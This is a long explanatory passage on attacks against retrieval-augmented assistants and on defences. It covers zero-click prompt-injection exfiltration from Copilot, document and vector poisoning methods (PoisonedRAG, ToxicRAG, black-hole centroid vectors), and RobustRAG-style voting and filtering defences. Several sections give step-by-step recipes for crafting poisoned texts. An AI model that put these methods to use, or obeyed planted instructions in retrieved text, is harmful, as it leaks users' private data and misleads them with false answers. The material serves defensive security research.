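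*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on June 11. Microsoft said no customers were affected. It ran both Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data, so it was well placed to check, but nobody outside the company can confirm its claim.

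*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, the product EchoLeak targeted. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Researchers discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. The victim had to click the link, a step that EchoLeak removed. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language model application that adversaries could use as a weapon, which is too broad given the earlier attack.

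### What a permission check can't see

An assistant can fail by retrieving a document that the user is not allowed to read, such as a chief executive's memo that turns up in an intern's search. Correct permissions prevent this failure, but they do not stop the assistant from retrieving a document that the user is allowed to read and that contains an attacker's instructions.

A permission check decides whether a user may read a document. The intern may not read the memo, so the software keeps the memo's chunk out of the prompt, where a planted instruction could otherwise extract it.

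In all three attacks, the victim was allowed to read the attacker's text, so the permission check correctly let it through. In ConfusedPilot, Eve had shared her report with Bob. Every member of the Slack workspace could read the public channel, and the EchoLeak email was in the recipient's own mailbox. The check doesn't cover who wrote a document or where the model's answer will go. It does limit the damage, because an attacker can steal only what the victim may read. An executive's AI assistant is therefore a more valuable target than an intern's.

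Ravia calls this kind of attack an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. To prevent it, software would need a rule about the whole prompt. For example, it could send an answer only to people who may read every chunk behind it:

readers(answer) = readers(chunk 1) ∩ readers(chunk 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(chunk k)

The symbol ∩ means that a person must be in all the groups. EchoLeak's sender could read the email but not the company's files, so this rule would block any answer that sent text from those files to the sender. The rule works only if the software controls every route by which an answer can leave. Tracking which chunk influenced which part of an answer would allow a less restrictive rule, but in 2024 RoyChowdhury and colleagues knew of no working monitor that did this inside a language model.

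### Keeping copied permissions current

The software can keep the memo out of the intern's search by copying each file's list of permitted readers to that file's chunks when it builds the index. The copy goes out of date as soon as someone changes the original list. Suppose an owner shares a memo with the whole company by mistake at 9:00 and withdraws access at 9:05. If the index copied the permissions at 9:02 and next updates at 10:00, the intern can retrieve the memo for 55 minutes after the owner corrected the mistake.

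Updating more often shortens the gap. Checking with the original file system whenever a user asks a question closes it, but takes a separate request for every candidate chunk. It also filters results after the search, which Arceo and Narsing found can leave too few.

The two methods work better together. The database can filter on the copied permissions first, then check the few remaining chunks against the file system's current permissions. An outdated copy could then hide a file that the user has recently gained access to, but it could not cause a leak.

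A live check would also catch deleted files, but not text that an owner has removed from a file the user can still open. To catch that, the software would also have to compare the chunk with the current version of the file. In the ConfusedPilot tests, removed text stayed in answers even longer than deleted files did. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that updating the index in real time slows answers and takes more computing power, and they consider some delay in updating acceptable for public or less sensitive documents.

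Copied permissions also don't carry over to an answer that uses the text. If Bob asks about a confidential plan and saves the reply in a folder that everyone can open, the new file inherits the folder's permissions.

### Separating untrusted text

Reddy and Gujral argue that software should never mix external emails with a user's internal documents in one prompt. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also prevent an assistant from comparing a supplier's offer with the company's budget. They suggest a milder version that marks external text with tags and instructs the model not to follow commands inside them. However, the model can still follow those commands, because the tags don't enforce the restriction.

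Even a model that obeyed the tags perfectly would be less useful. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks the assistant to summarize a sales report according to the company's tutorial. To do this, the assistant has to follow instructions in a retrieved document.

Separating internal from external text would not have stopped Eve or the attacker on Slack, since the text both wrote was internal. A company that treated all its employees' documents as untrusted would leave the assistant almost nothing to use.

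### Limiting where output can go

The remaining option is to let the model read the planted instructions but give it no way to send data out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post about Ravia's report, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a route for sending data out. Amazon removed one such route from its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*.

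Most products allow requests to some destinations, and flaws reported in 2026 show that an approved service can pass data to an attacker. In January, Willison described a flaw in the email assistant Superhuman AI. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including financial and medical messages, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, and those forms save any data in a request. The company has fixed the flaw.

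In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reported a one-click attack that could steal emails, meeting details and login codes from Microsoft 365 Copilot. On December 3, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Copilot that required no clicks. The team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, also found these three. Each began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. The table combines the accounts in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) and *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026).

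| Route out | How the data left | Date of fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | The browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's Bing servers passed the data in its address to the attacker | November 15 |
| Generated files | Copilot saved an Office document or PDF with the data in a link, and Microsoft's background processing sent it out | November 11 |
| Code interpreter | Python code that Copilot ran broke out of its network isolation and sent the data directly | September 17 |

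In tests of the generated-files attack, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Restrictions on what the chat window displays could not have stopped this. Antipov notes that Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that the code interpreter had no network access. Faisal reports that Microsoft's filters for planted instructions blocked none of the three attacks. Cato knew of no affected customers.

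All three attacks stayed within the user's own permissions, so better permission checks would not have helped. The attacks also don't test whether products keep copied permissions up to date.

Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The company sells protection against such attacks, but its criticism is fair, since Copilot was still following instructions in strangers' emails more than a year after Microsoft's fix. Output limits are still a more promising defence than filters for planted text, because engineers can list and test the routes by which an assistant can send data, but can't list every way to phrase an instruction. However, new features such as writing files or running code add more routes. Attackers can also now search for these routes faster by using AI agents, as Cato did to design tests and analyse Copilot's refusals.

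Output limits would not have helped Bob, because Eve wasn't trying to get data out of the company. The false sales figures reached him through the chat window, where Copilot is supposed to send its answers.

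## PoisonedRAG: planting documents that retrieval will pick

Eve's false sales figures did not fool Copilot until she added statements aimed at the assistant. Attackers can sometimes change an answer without such statements, using documents that contain only false claims in ordinary prose. A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing in these documents. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) added five such documents per question to collections of up to 8.8 million texts. In most of the tests, the language model then gave the attacker's chosen answer to more than 90% of the questions.

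### Two conditions

The attacker starts with a question and a false answer to it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook of Apple. Each planted text must then meet two conditions:

- The retrieval condition: the text's vector must score high enough against the question to be among the top k.
- The generation condition: a language model that reads the text must give the chosen answer.

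A planted document must be retrieved and must also supply the attacker's answer, and these requirements can conflict. A copy of the question would match the question perfectly but contain no answer. A convincing false article about OpenAI's leadership might score lower than the genuine ones and never reach the model.

In the toy store, the question about hotel prices has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the genuine chunk A scores 0.96. If an attacker plants a chunk with the vector (0.7, 0.714, 0), it scores 0.42 + 0.57 = 0.99 and outranks A. With k = 1, the model receives only the planted chunk. With k = 2, it also receives A, and the attack succeeds only if the model bases its answer on the planted chunk.

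### A text in two parts

Zou and colleagues avoid the conflict by writing each planted text P in two parts, S and I, and joining them:

P = S ⊕ I

I is there to persuade the model, and S is there to get the text retrieved. The attacker writes I first:

1. The attacker asks a language model for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to the false answer.
2. The attacker gives the passage to a language model along with the question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker generates another passage, up to a limit of 50 attempts.
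3. The attacker puts S in front of the passage that worked.

Step 2 took GPT-4 between one and three attempts on average. For the OpenAI question, it wrote a short news item in which Cook joined the company as chief executive in a surprising 2024 leadership change.

The simplest choice for S is the question itself, since no text is more similar to a question than its own wording. This requires no access to the retriever (the embedding model and the search that uses it). Zou and colleagues call this setting "black-box", but it is stricter than usual because the attacker can't even query the retriever. The attacker can't query the system's language model or read the knowledge base in either setting.

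An attacker who has a copy of the embedding model can improve on the plain question by searching for the S that brings the whole text closest to it:

S = argmax over S′ of sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

Here f_Q embeds the question Q, f_T embeds stored texts, and sim is the similarity score. Zou and colleagues start with the question and replace tokens in it to raise the score. They choose the replacements with HotFlip, which estimates their effect using the embedding model's gradients, a measure of how much the score would change if the input changed slightly. This process took about 26 seconds per text.

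### Success rates in 2024

Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections of questions and texts. For each question, they had GPT-4 invent a false answer and planted five texts. The system retrieved the top five texts per question. Before the attack, it answered 70–83% of the questions correctly.

The table gives the range across eight language models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna.

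| Collection | Stored texts | Success without access to the retriever | Success with access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 74–93% |

Access to the retriever made little difference, and sometimes the attack did worse with it. Zou and colleagues suspect that the token replacements slightly damage the text's meaning, and that the plain question at the start may itself make the model more likely to give the attacker's answer. The choice of embedding model also mattered little. Across the three they tried, the attack succeeded in 83–100% of cases without access to the retriever.

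PoisonedRAG counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. Checking one collection by hand gave success rates at most eight percentage points lower, so the automatic count exaggerates only a little.

The models are a bigger limitation. They were current when the paper first appeared in February 2024, but they are several generations old now.

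Zou and colleagues also tested each half of the text separately. With the question alone, retrieval worked almost perfectly, but the attack succeeded in only 2–6% of cases. The false passage alone succeeded in 69% of cases on Natural Questions, 57% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. This may be the more worrying result for the owner of a knowledge base, because a short false statement on the right subject often works with nothing added to help it rank, and someone could plant one without knowing anything about embeddings.

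### When the model also sees genuine texts

The main experiment planted five texts and retrieved five, so 89–100% of the retrieved texts were planted. The model had little or no genuine text to compare them with, only what it had learned in training, and its prompt instructed it to answer from the retrieved texts. A success rate above 90% is not very surprising under those conditions.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports a more demanding test in an appendix to the preprint, with a fixed number of planted texts among the five retrieved. The table shows the results for an attacker without access to the retriever.

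| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One false text among four genuine ones therefore succeeded about half the time. The genuine texts did not always contain the right answer, since the system failed on 17–30% of the questions even without an attack, and in those cases little would have contradicted the false text. When a genuine text did contain the right answer, the model could still use it. For example, GPT-4 was asked who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?" and was given a planted text that named John Newton and a genuine one that named William Chatterton Dix. It answered Dix.

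Retrieving more texts dilutes the planted ones further, but estimates of how much this helps differ. Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts and planted five, and the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA. With the same numbers of texts, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, found success rates of 87% on HotpotQA, 67% on Natural Questions and 64% on MS MARCO. They used GPT-3.5, whereas the default in the original study was PaLM 2, which may explain part of the gap. Both models are old, so neither study gives a good estimate for a system built today.

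### Attacks with a single document

Planting five similar texts per question takes more effort than planting one and is easier to spot. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which limits the attacker to one text per question. The basic version follows a template that calls the correct answer outdated and presents the false one as current. In another version, a language model rewrites the template to read more naturally. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed AuthChain, which supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority.

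Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, combined these ideas in September 2026. Their attack presents the false answer as an update to established knowledge:

1. A language model gives the correct answer to the question, which becomes the "previously accepted" fact.
2. The model invents a short series of events, such as discoveries or policy changes, that seem to make this answer obsolete.
3. It lists up to 15 institutions that supposedly endorse the false answer.
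4. It combines everything in one paragraph of at most 220 words.
5. A language model reads the paragraph and answers the question. If it doesn't give the false answer, the attacker's model revises the paragraph, up to twice.

In one example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted text says earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise. It claims that a labelling error has since been corrected using newly catalogued studio contracts, and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

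This is a clever way to deal with a model that has already learned the right answer. Companies use RAG partly so that new documents can override a model's training, and the planted text looks like such a document. A genuine text that names Greg Wise does not clearly contradict it either, because the planted text gives a reason why older sources would name him.

Lu and colleagues compared ToxicRAG with the earlier attacks, allowing each attack one document per question and retrieving five texts. The table gives the range of results across four language models.

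| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG's low scores roughly match the 44–54% it achieved in its own tests with one planted text out of five. A text that explains away the correct answer seems to work much better than one that only asserts a false answer.

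The results for Natural Questions and HotpotQA are weak evidence about retrieval, however, because the stores were tiny. Lu and colleagues kept only the genuine passages that belonged to their 100 questions. For Natural Questions, this left between 115 and 127 genuine passages beside 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the store was planted. Some of the retrieved texts were probably planted for other questions. In a full collection, genuine passages on the subject would have taken their places.

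The MS MARCO store was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages, and the results there show the conflict between the two conditions. Planted texts reached the top five for 88% of questions with PoisonedRAG, which repeats the question, but for only 66% with ToxicRAG, which doesn't. ToxicRAG's success rate was 61–63%, close to the 66% limit set by retrieval, so the model nearly always gave the attacker's answer when it received a planted text.

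ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain is also less certain than it appears in the table. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks did not necessarily face the same questions. When Lu and colleagues later compared embedding models, one setting used the same language model and embedding model as the main experiment. ToxicRAG scored 71% on Natural Questions in that setting, compared with 88% in the main table. This 17-point difference is larger than any of its leads over the best competitor, which were at most 11 points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't claim statistical significance.

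The four language models were small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, with four to eight billion parameters. Commercial assistants use far more capable models. A stronger model might notice that an archive is invented, or give more weight to several genuine sources than to a single odd one. But it might also more faithfully follow the instruction to rely on the retrieved text. These results don't show which effect is larger.

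### Passages aimed at every question

An attacker who doesn't know what people will ask needs a text that ranks highly for many different questions. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed how to produce one with a copy of the embedding model and a sample of typical questions. They look for the passage a with the highest average score across the sample:

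a = argmax over a′ of (1/n) Σ E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a′)

E_q embeds the n sample questions qᵢ, and E_p embeds the passage. The average of the dot products equals the dot product of the passage vector with the average question vector, so the attack in effect tries to match the passage to that average.

The attacker starts with an ordinary passage of 50 tokens. At each of 5,000 steps, the attacker picks a token at random and uses gradients, as HotFlip does, to choose a replacement that should raise the average score. To produce several passages, the attacker first groups similar questions, then creates one passage for each group.

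Zhong and colleagues counted a success when at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for a question that the attack had not used. The table shows results on Natural Questions, with about 2.7 million stored texts.

| Embedding model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
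| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several collections | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With Contriever, which was trained without matched pairs of questions and passages, a single planted passage appeared in the results for most questions. One passage had almost no effect on the other four models, which were trained on such pairs. With 500 passages, still less than 0.02% of the store, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every model.

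The sample questions don't have to come from the target's own users. Zhong and colleagues built fifty passages for Contriever using questions from Natural Questions, and these passages also appeared in the results for 94% of questions about finance and 97% of questions from Quora. The lowest rate on the eight other collections was 70%.

The attack depends on building passages for the embedding model the system uses. Passages built for one model succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against a closely related model and never against one from a different family. They also never succeeded against BM25 keyword search, so a hybrid search system would probably rank them lower.

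Once retrieved, the passages must also mislead the model, but they read as nonsense. When Zou and colleagues tried them in a full RAG system, they took up nearly all the top search results but produced the chosen false answer in only 1–3% of cases. An attacker can keep part of a passage readable, but it is then retrieved less often. Zhong and colleagues fixed the opening words as a conspiracy slogan about chemtrails and let the attack change only the rest. Ten such passages appeared for 59.6% of questions, compared with 98.1% for ten unrestricted ones.

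### The empty centre of embedding space

The black-hole attack, first described in April 2026, also targets every question, but it plants vectors instead of searching for suitable text. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, it exploits hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be the nearest neighbours of very many others.

For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles to each other, and their average, or centroid, is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any two of the vectors are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, but each is only about 0.82 from the centroid. Each vector's cosine similarity is also higher with the centroid (about 0.58) than with the other two vectors (0). A chunk placed at the centroid would be the nearest neighbour of all three.

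Something similar happens with large sets of random vectors. If x and y are two of them, c is their centroid and m is their total variance (the variances of all the dimensions added together), the average squared distances are approximately:

‖x − c‖² ≈ m and ‖x − y‖² ≈ 2m

A typical vector is therefore about 1.41 times as far from another vector as from the centroid. On a flat page with enough dots, most dots would still have a neighbour much closer than the centre. In hundreds of dimensions, however, a distance adds up many small differences that tend to average out, so nearly all pairs are about the same distance apart. Even a vector's nearest neighbour can then be farther away than the centroid.

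The paper proves that this holds for normally distributed vectors if enough dimensions vary substantially. The number of such dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. In simulations, the centroid was almost never the nearest neighbour with 10 dimensions but always was with 1,000.

In real stores, the region around the centroid is almost empty, probably because a text there would have to be about every subject at once, and nobody writes such texts. A vector planted there therefore faces little competition from genuine documents.

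A single centroid doesn't work well in a large store, because texts form clusters by subject and a question about medicine may be far from the centre of the whole store. The attack therefore sorts the stored vectors into more than 3,000 clusters and plants vectors near the centre of each. In tests with clusters of about 100 vectors, the centroid was closer than any stored vector in at least 74% of cases by cosine similarity and 84% by ordinary distance.

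### How many vectors, and what access

The paper's main experiments plant vectors equal to 1% of the store, a number it describes as small. That is about 27,000 vectors for Natural Questions, 52,000 for HotpotQA and 88,000 for MS MARCO. The attack needs so many partly because it is meant to fill all of the top ten places for every kind of question. With 0.1% of the store, planted vectors took 41% of those places on HotpotQA, 17% on Natural Questions and 15% on MS MARCO.

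The table shows the share of top-ten results that were planted vectors, depending on what the attacker could copy. All figures are for attacks using Contriever and 1% of the store.

| What the attacker has | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the stored vectors | 77% | 53% | 55% |
| A tenth of the stored vectors | 62% | 26% | 19% |
| No stored vectors, but the same embedding model and public questions | 93% | 81% | 39% |

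On two of the three collections, the attacker did better without access to any stored vectors. Embedding models tend to place questions in a different region from documents because their form differs. Vectors planted at the centres of public questions are therefore closer to users' questions than vectors planted among the documents. In a wider test, the attack using public questions took more than 30% of the places in the results on 10 of 14 collections. It had little effect on the other four, where the questions resembled the stored texts.

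The attack worked about equally well with exact search and three kinds of approximate index. It also worked on a store of 138 million texts. In a test with LongRAG, a system that answers questions from long documents, the quality of the answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions. (The scores measure the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100.)

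Every version of the attack requires the ability to write vectors directly into the store. Someone who uploads a file to a shared folder can't do this, because the company's own software computes the vector from the text. An intruder in an open database like those UpGuard found often could, but an intruder who can delete the genuine documents has little need for a geometric attack.

Public datasets are a more plausible route. Sites such as Hugging Face host collections of texts with precomputed vectors, and a developer may load one without checking it. In tests on three such collections, planted vectors took 71–76% of the top-ten places and appeared for at least 94% of questions. A developer can prevent this by ignoring the supplied vectors and embedding the text again. The paper calls this too expensive to do often, but a developer would need to do it only once, when loading the data.

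The attacker also can't choose a different false answer for each question, because retrieval returns the same vectors for thousands of questions. The attack is therefore better suited to vandalism, a link to a fraudulent website or hidden instructions than to a specific lie about hotel prices.

### How closely the tests resemble real systems

Critics usually object that poisoning research assumes too much, namely that the attacker knows the exact question, that anyone can write to the knowledge base, and that the system retrieves once and answers without checking the retrieved text.

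An attacker needs to guess the subject of a question but not its exact wording. When GPT-4 reworded the questions after Zou and colleagues had planted their texts, the version of the attack without access to the retriever still succeeded in 79–93% of cases, compared with 91–99% for the original wording. Many questions to a company assistant are predictable, and EchoLeak relied on this too, with an email that covered common office topics. The planted texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of unrelated questions and changed none of the answers, so an owner who tested the system with other questions would probably notice nothing.

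Write access varies more. ConfusedPilot needed only a shared file, and employees, suppliers and job applicants routinely add documents to company systems. For public sources, Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's pages. The attack is harder than that figure suggests, because Wikipedia's editors remove many false edits, and an edit matters only if someone copies the page before the edit is removed.

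Zou and colleagues also stored each planted text whole, skipping a step that could weaken the attack on edited pages. A real system would split an edited page into chunks, and 40 false words in an 800-token chunk would affect its vector much less than if they were stored alone. An attacker who can upload a separate short document avoids this problem.

Zou and colleagues tried more elaborate systems as well. The table gives success rates without access to the retriever.

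| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic RAG | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Chatbot with 21 million passages from Wikipedia | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Self-RAG, in which the model decides when to use retrieved text and criticises its own answers | 77% | 87% | 73% |
| CRAG, in which another model rates the retrieved texts | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Agent that reasons and searches in several steps | 72% | 58% | 52% |

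The size of the store made almost no difference, because a text that repeats the question outranks nearly everything else in it. The extra checks in Self-RAG and CRAG helped somewhat, but they mainly test relevance, and planted texts are highly relevant. The agent was the hardest target, probably because it wrote its own search queries and could look for more evidence, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Agents have improved a great deal since this test, so the result is only a rough guide to current ones.

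ConfusedPilot is better evidence about commercial products because it tested Copilot itself. Copilot cited both reports when Eve's contained only false figures, which suggests that PoisonedRAG's rates overstate the danger for products that cite several sources. But ConfusedPilot did not test a text like ToxicRAG's, which gives a reason to dismiss the genuine report without addressing the assistant.

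Mu and colleagues found that poisoning was the largest category in the literature on RAG security, with 28.4% of papers, about twice the share on general defences. That share doesn't show how often attackers use poisoning. The experiments on PoisonedRAG, ToxicRAG and the black-hole attack all ran on the researchers' own systems, and the companies that scanned open vector databases reported no altered data. An owner would also find real cases hard to recognise, because a wrong answer from a planted document looks much like an ordinary model error. To tell them apart, someone would have to record which chunks the model received and check where each one came from.

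## RobustRAG: answering correctly despite poisoned documents

In an ordinary RAG prompt, one planted text can change how the model treats the genuine ones. ToxicRAG's paragraphs do this by calling older sources outdated, and Eve's report did it by claiming priority over Alice's. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each retrieved passage alone and software combines the answers. A planted passage can still corrupt the answer based on it, but not the answers based on other passages.

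### A vote among five passages

Suppose an employee asks for the company's hotel limit, which is 150 euros, and an attacker has planted passages that say it is 400. The system retrieves five passages, the model answers once for each, and the system returns the most common answer. If a passage doesn't mention the limit, the model replies "I don't know", and the system ignores that reply.

| Retrieved passages | Votes for 150 | Votes for 400 | Result |
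| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 honest with the limit, 1 planted | 4 | 1 | Correct |
| 3 honest with the limit, 2 planted | 3 | 2 | Correct |
| 2 honest with the limit, 3 planted | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
| 1 honest with the limit, 3 honest without it, 1 planted | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 1 honest with the limit, 2 honest without it, 2 planted | 1 | 2 | Wrong |

A majority of unpoisoned passages therefore does not guarantee a correct answer. In the tied case, four of the five passages are unpoisoned, but only one supports the correct answer. The result is worse if that passage originally ranked fifth, because the planted passage pushes it out of the results and wins the vote 1–0.

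Xiang and colleagues retrieved their passages with Google Search, where many pages repeat the same fact, but a company may state its hotel limit in only one document. Overlapping chunks help a little, since OpenAI's default settings store most text twice and could give the correct document two votes. But an attacker who can upload one file can usually upload three, which could outvote it.

RobustRAG's protection comes from separating the passages; voting alone doesn't provide it. *TriShieldRAG* had models from three vendors read the same passages together and then vote. The same planted texts misled all three models, so their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time.

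### Combining answers in free text

A simple vote works for multiple-choice questions. In free text, "150 euros" and "the limit is 150" are the same answer in different words, so RobustRAG counts keywords instead:

1. The model answers from each passage separately, and software discards the "I don't know" replies.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each remaining answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word in one answer doesn't raise its count.
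3. Software drops keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model answers the question again using only the surviving keywords, without the passages.

For longer texts, RobustRAG can combine the answers while the model is writing them. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when reading each passage separately. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If no token has a clear lead, the model chooses the next one without using any passage.

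### What the certificate guarantees

Here, a certificate is a proof that the answer to a particular question stays correct whatever the attacker writes. It covers attackers who know the defence, the model, the knowledge base and the question, but assumes they can insert at most k′ passages into the k the system retrieves.

The proof is simplest for multiple choice. Inserting k′ passages pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones, so k − k′ remain. The answer is safe if it is correct and:

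votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

In the hotel example with one planted passage, the four honest passages give 150 a lead of four, which the attacker can reduce only to three. For keywords, the procedure finds every keyword the attacker could push above or below the cut-off, runs the model on every combination of them, and takes the worst result. It stops without a result if there are more than 15 such keywords.

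Calculating the certificate requires knowing the correct answer and having a clean set of passages. Researchers can therefore measure the share of test questions that are safe, but a working assistant can't use the certificate to tell a user whether the current answer is safe. The scoring is also lenient, since an answer that contains the right text counts as correct even if it also includes a wrong figure.

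The keyword method can also let a planted keyword through when few passages produce an answer. At the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers, so if only five passages produce one, a single appearance is enough. The certification procedure in Xiang and colleagues' paper considers only keywords from answers based on unpoisoned passages and seems to miss this case. Their certified figures for short answers may therefore be too high, unless the software handles it separately.

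### Accuracy and cost

Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question and allowed one planted passage. They used 100 questions per collection and 50 biographies. The table gives results for voting on multiple-choice questions and for the keyword method on the other tasks. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer is proven to be correct despite the planted passage. For biographies, all three columns show a quality score from 0 to 100.

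| Model and task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, multiple-choice news questions | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2, short-answer news questions | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice news questions | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
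| GPT-3.5, short-answer news questions | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 58.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

The defence barely lowers Llama 2's scores on questions, but it lowers those of GPT-3.5, the stronger model, by 4 to 9 points on questions and 17 on biographies. Xiang and colleagues describe the loss as negligible to small, which fits the Llama 2 results better.

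Certified accuracy is a minimum, and real attacks did less damage than this worst case. With the Mistral model and short-answer news questions, RobustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% to 15% and raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 72%. Attack success stayed at or below 15% in all the tests. These attacks weren't designed to beat RobustRAG, but that matters less than for other defences because of the certificate.

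The guarantee weakens as the attacker gains more control. More than half of the multiple-choice questions remained certified when three of the ten passages were planted, but none did with five. An attacker who can edit genuine passages can remove the most useful one, not just the lowest-ranked. In that case, Mistral's certified accuracy on short-answer news questions fell from 38% to 28%.

RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG on one graphics card. Its ten separate calls take less than ten times as long because each processes only one passage. Retrieving more passages requires more computation. Bin Munir and colleagues retrieved 50 and counted 31 to 36 model calls per question.

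Any method that processes passages separately has trouble with questions that require combining facts from several of them. If one document gives the limit for expensive cities and another lists those cities, neither is enough on its own to answer a question about the limit in Oslo. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but didn't test this. Bin Munir and colleagues tried a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts, and got 5% accuracy in one experiment and 53% in a smaller one with the same setting. They couldn't explain the difference.

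### An outside test

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method on a Llama 3 model, using only five passages per question. Another language model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim or merely mentioned it.

With one planted passage, the keyword method cut endorsements of the false answer on Natural Questions from 42 to 20 out of 100. It didn't help on HotpotQA, where the undefended system endorsed the false answer to 35 of 100 questions and the keyword method did so for 38% of the 79 that Dahal and Xiong used to compare defences. As the vote example predicts, the keyword method failed when all five passages were planted, endorsing the false answer to 71% of the compared HotpotQA questions and 57% of those from Natural Questions.

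A defence called TrustRAG did much better. It filters passages by grouping their embeddings and has the model resolve conflicts. With five planted passages, the model gave the false answer to about 10% of the HotpotQA questions in the comparison and 3% of those from Natural Questions. It probably answered from what it had learned in training, which works for public facts but not for a company's hotel limit.

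The simplest defence made results worse. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsements with one planted passage rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

How researchers count successful attacks also affects which defence looks best. When Dahal and Xiong checked only whether the attacker's answer appeared in the model's response, TrustRAG seemed to prevent 20 false answers on HotpotQA and cause 20 new ones. When they read the responses, they confirmed 16 of the prevented cases but only 6 of the new ones. In the other 14 new cases, the model had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it.

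### Filtering passages before the model reads them

A filter tries to remove planted passages, so the model can still read the remaining ones together. TRIS, which Bin Munir and colleagues published in September 2026, has three layers:

- A different embedding model converts the retrieved passages into new vectors. Software sorts these into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- Software compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage, and removes passages that nearly repeat it.
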